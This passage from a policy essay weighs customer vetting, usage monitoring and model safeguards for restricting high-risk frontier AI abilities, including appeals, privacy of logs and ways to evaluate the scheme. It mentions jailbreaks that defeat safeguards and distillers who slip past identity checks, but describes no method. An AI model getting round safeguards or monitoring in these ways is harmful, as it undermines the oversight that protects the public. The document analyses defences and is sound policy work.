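The check is equally accurate in both columns, but the results differ because one applicant in 100 is bad, compared with one customer in 10,000. If each flag takes an employee an hour to investigate, the broad check takes about 10,000 hours, a year's work for five or six people, and the narrow one about 100. A developer with 100 flags can call each applicant's employer, but one with 10,000 will be tempted to refuse everyone flagged, which is how over-compliance starts.

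The narrow check doesn't cover the 50 bad customers who don't apply. That is acceptable only if safeguards block the high-risk ability in the ordinary version of the model, and safeguards sometimes fail. The example also assumes that nobody applies twice. Someone who applies under ten false identities, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, has a 40 per cent chance of getting through at least once. People who apply for a dangerous ability also probably prepare better lies than the average bad customer, so the check may catch fewer than 95 per cent of them. On the other hand, a developer can demand much better evidence from 5,000 people than from a million.

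### Which abilities should need permission?

The list should be short and describe abilities, such as writing working attack code for a power grid. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a scheme that would work this way. It sorts risky requests into categories and requires proof for each, so someone who asks about the surface proteins of viruses might need a biosafety certificate. Without one, the response would range from extra logging to refusal.

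Another option is to restrict whole models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow anonymous use of deliberately limited models, require registration for stronger ones, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes. This is easier to administer, but it would require vetting even for low-risk uses, such as an accountant checking a spreadsheet with a frontier model.

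Broad triggers inconvenience many harmless users. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed a filter that had sent biology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced these transfers by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone could use the next version to find software flaws, but not to write code that exploits them. This wider access and more precise filters together reduced interruptions for programmers by about 60 per cent.

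A regulator should write the list, publish it and explain each entry. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it. It criticises a US executive order of June 2026 that uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government may preview before release. Attackers already know that attack code is useful, and the regulator can keep its detailed tests secret. That should answer officials who might object that a public list tells attackers what to look for.

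The list also needs regular review. BlueDot Impact suggests making an ability more widely available once society has adapted to it. An ability should also come off the list when open-weight models are equally good at it, because the check then mainly burdens honest customers.

Distillers may never ask for a listed ability, so the developer should also examine accounts whose pattern of use suggests copying.

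### Who should check, and what should they ask?

A cloud company or authorised reseller should collect the documents from its own customers, because it already has their contracts and payment details. The developer should be accountable for the result, because it can cut off access and is best placed to see how people use the model.

Resellers could keep their customer lists from the developer by sending it only a code for each user and the result of the check. The developer could still see that a series of strange requests came from one user, and could demand the name from the reseller if it had specific grounds for suspicion.

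A dishonest reseller might issue codes without checking anyone, much as mineral exporters have put genuine tags on smuggled ore. Paperwork would not reveal this, so an auditor could send false applicants to each reseller, as researchers did with sellers of shell companies. The developer could then withdraw the high-risk ability from resellers that approved them.

Applicants should prove who they are, who owns their organisation, how they plan to use the ability, and that they have permission for the work. A security tester could show a contract with the company whose systems it will attack. Ownership matters because a shell company might pass the other tests. For high-risk abilities, a developer could reasonably refuse an honest firm that a hostile government might force to share its access. Banning firms from ordinary use based on ownership excludes many more harmless firms, and Anthropic's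 ban did not stop distillation.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, warns that vetted users may share their login details, that institutions differ in how well they supervise staff, and that verifying someone's identity does not verify their intentions. Developers can make sharing harder. OpenAI, for example, requires individuals in its vetted cybersecurity programme to sign in with a physical security key, so a password alone is not enough. A developer can judge intentions only partly from the application, so it also has to monitor how the customer uses the model.

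### How do customer checks compare with other controls?

| Control | When it acts | Who may get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer check | Before access | Someone with genuine papers and a false purpose, or with a borrowed account |
| Monitoring of use | During and after use | Someone who needs only one answer, or spreads a task over several providers |
| Safeguards in and around the model | At each request | Someone who finds wording that defeats them |

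Developers should rely mainly on monitoring to stop distillers, propagandists and fraud, because it has caught distillers and propagandists whom identity and location checks missed. Monitoring may come too late to stop a biological weapon, so for that risk developers have to rely on safeguards and on checks before access.

Safeguards protect privacy best because a model can refuse a request without knowing who sent it. Customer checks let the developer relax those safeguards for a vetted hospital, and the useful work this allows may be a bigger benefit than the number of criminals the checks stop.

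Developers can also help defenders without giving them full access to a model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests research on limiting a general-purpose model to specific defensive tasks. Developers could then vet a hospital much more lightly before letting it scan its own software for flaws, although the limited model would not suit a professional tester who has to improvise.

None of the three controls is enough alone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's response to the June order, said the company suspected that no provider could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round safeguards. The narrow check in the example above depends on those safeguards, so the developer also has to monitor people who never applied for anything.

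### Who should see the records?

Developers cannot find a pattern across accounts if they delete every request immediately. Anthropic therefore began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5, but many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Two newer designs try to allow monitoring while preserving confidentiality.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI is testing a system, Private Safety Processing, that also looks for patterns across requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), this system sends OpenAI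 a narrowly defined safety signal without breaking the promise not to retain customers' data.

For high-risk abilities, a scheme should send serious warnings to the developer as well as the customer. Warning the customer works well if a thief has stolen a bank's login details or an employee has gone rogue. But if the customer's own managers are responsible, they learn from the warning that someone has noticed. Banks report suspicious payments without telling the customer for this reason. The warning to the developer would give the account's code and the type of misuse. The developer's staff could read the requests only after such a warning, and would have to record why.

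The privacy objection remains serious. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring the training of models. A passport linked to a chat history could reveal a named person's illness or political views. Under a narrow scheme, most people would never show a passport. For those who do, one company could hold the documents and another the requests, and connecting the two would require a serious warning or a court order. A hacker or a government could still combine the records, so both companies should delete them after a fixed time. A year might be reasonable for high-risk use, because distillers and criminals can take months to detect.

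Regulators need usage totals and reports of serious incidents, but rarely the text of conversations. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that US states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Foreign customers may object to any reporting to Washington. Allison and Triolo suggested an answer when the US planned identity checks for cloud companies. Developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information by agreement.

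### What should happen when someone fails?

An applicant who fails a check should lose access only to the high-risk ability, unless there is evidence of abuse. A tester with incomplete paperwork, for example, could still use the model to write invoices. Four other rules would also reduce over-compliance.

A workable scheme would include a **safe harbour**, which is legal protection for a developer that followed the required steps in good faith but was deceived. Without it, developers might refuse whole groups of customers for fear of missing one criminal, as banks have done. But it could also protect developers that merely fill in forms, so a developer should lose it for ignoring warnings or repeatedly failing tests with fake applicants. A developer should also lose it for refusing a whole country or profession without looking at individual evidence.

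**Notice and appeal.** OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification for its vetted cybersecurity programme or explain the checks behind it. When OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process, it removed the affected people's access, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Checking them again may have been necessary, but they deserved a decision by a fixed date and a person who could correct a mistake. A reason such as "we could not confirm that your company exists" reveals little to criminals. If a fuller explanation would expose an investigation, an independent reviewer could see the file instead.

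Users also need notice of restrictions that are less obvious than a refusal, because they can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. Anthropic at first hid a safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. After protests, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

A workable scheme would need routes for people without standard documents. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic would ask some users with flagged accounts for identity documents, so that they could appeal instead of losing the account. This spares everyone else the check, but does not help a refugee whose passport has expired. In biology, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable affiliation with an organisation, and its *Life Science Research Special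 Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. An independent researcher may have neither an affiliation nor a service agreement.

A university or professional body could vouch for such people or let them work under its supervision. Impostors would try this route too, so new users could start with a narrow set of tasks, low limits and closer monitoring.

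The US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June order, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. So sudden orders encourage companies to gather data from everyone in case they need it. A law could require 30 days' notice before a restriction on a class of customers takes effect, with an exception for emergencies. An emergency order should expire after two weeks unless officials give reasons for renewing it.

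Officials would need a way to recognise an emergency. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others can discover it. On Anthropic's account, the June technique would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. Government testers should do the scoring, since a developer has an interest in a low score.

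### Large firms, poorer countries and unchecked models

Large developers can spread the cost of compliance staff over more customers than small ones can, and large security firms already have the credentials that checks require. A scheme limited to high-risk abilities would reduce these advantages, because a start-up that sells a recipe chatbot would have no duties. Shared checks would help firms that do sell high-risk abilities, because an applicant could pass once and take the result to several developers, just as hundreds of phone and component makers rely on one smelter audit.

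Developers can share customer checks only if their systems are compatible. The OECD's *Enhancing Resilience Through Traceability* reports that companies surveyed about tracing minerals most often named poor compatibility between systems as the greatest obstacle. Developers should therefore agree on a common format before each builds its own. Sharing also makes mistakes more serious, since one wrong refusal could shut a customer out everywhere. Each developer should be free to accept a customer the shared check rejected, if it can justify doing so.

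Organisations in poorer countries have a harder time getting access to AI tools for cyber defence. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, only US organisations could use it, though the company was working with the government to admit foreign partners. OpenAI's vetted cybersecurity programme is not open in every region. A hospital in Ghana may therefore have weaker tools than one in Ohio against the same attackers.

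Developers could accept local credentials and let a national cybersecurity team or university vet local applicants. Some of these institutions may be weak or under political pressure, so the developer would still have to monitor use. None of this helps if the US government forbids the export. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* calls for international standards, partly because its scheme for cloud companies would otherwise be less effective in the long run. Agreed standards for vetting users would also give foreign applicants some protection against sudden exclusion.

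Some users will leave for models that nobody checks. RUSI warns that American restrictions encourage other countries to rely on open weights, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Narrow checks give ordinary companies little reason to switch, and most of those known to have switched did so for price and flexibility. Criminals have a stronger reason, and the scheme only delays them until an open-weight model catches up. If that delay is too short for defenders to prepare, as it may be with biological weapons, a government would also have to consider whether to let developers publish the weights.

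### How to find out whether it works

For at least six months before the scheme starts, an independent evaluator should record how much misuse developers find, how often they refuse people, and what unauthorised resellers charge. Some of this information exists, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for the second half of 2025. About 3 per cent of appeals succeeded, equivalent to 0.1 per cent of the bans. Neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans, because most people did not appeal and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. An outside reviewer could estimate that rate much better by examining a random sample of 1,000 bans.

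The scheme should then start at different times for different groups. Section 1502 and the Congolese mining ban came so close together that researchers still cannot separate their effects. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing at random which authorised resellers begin in January and which in July. Delaying checks on help with biological weapons for the sake of an experiment would be reckless, so those should start everywhere at once. The regulator could still randomise less dangerous choices, such as which documents to require or how quickly to answer appeals.

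Comparing the two groups of resellers could mislead if bad customers move between them. Suppose each group has 100 cases of misuse a year, and checks in the first group drive 30 of its cases to the second. The first group now has 70 cases and the second 130, so misuse looks 46 per cent lower where checks apply, even though the total is still 200. The evaluator therefore has to count misuse across all providers and also look for it outside them.

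| Question | What to measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does misuse fall? | Confirmed cases, and how many false applicants get through | Better monitoring finds more cases even if misuse is falling |
| Do honest people lose access? | A random sample of refusals, waiting times, and test applications from honest people in different countries | People who expect refusal may never apply |
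| Does misuse move elsewhere? | Prices and sales of unauthorised access, and attacks that investigators trace to open-weight models | Open models may spread because they are cheaper |

A fall in the number of flagged customers would not by itself show that the scheme works. The value of metals that US customs detained under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act fell from a peak of $18 million to almost nothing. The OECD cannot tell whether companies traced their supplies better, avoided risky sources or faced different enforcement. Using test applicants avoids part of this problem, because the evaluator knows which of them are false. It is also the best available measure for catastrophic misuse, which is too rare to count.

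The regulator should publish its targets in advance and let the scheme expire after three years unless the legislature renews it. For example, the targets might be that no more than one false applicant in 20 gets through, that outside reviewers overturn fewer than one refusal in 50, and that most honest applicants get an answer within two weeks. If the checks miss the first target, the regulator should demand better evidence from applicants or drop the checks. If they miss the other two, it should shorten the list of abilities or pay for more reviewers before extending the scheme to anyone else.
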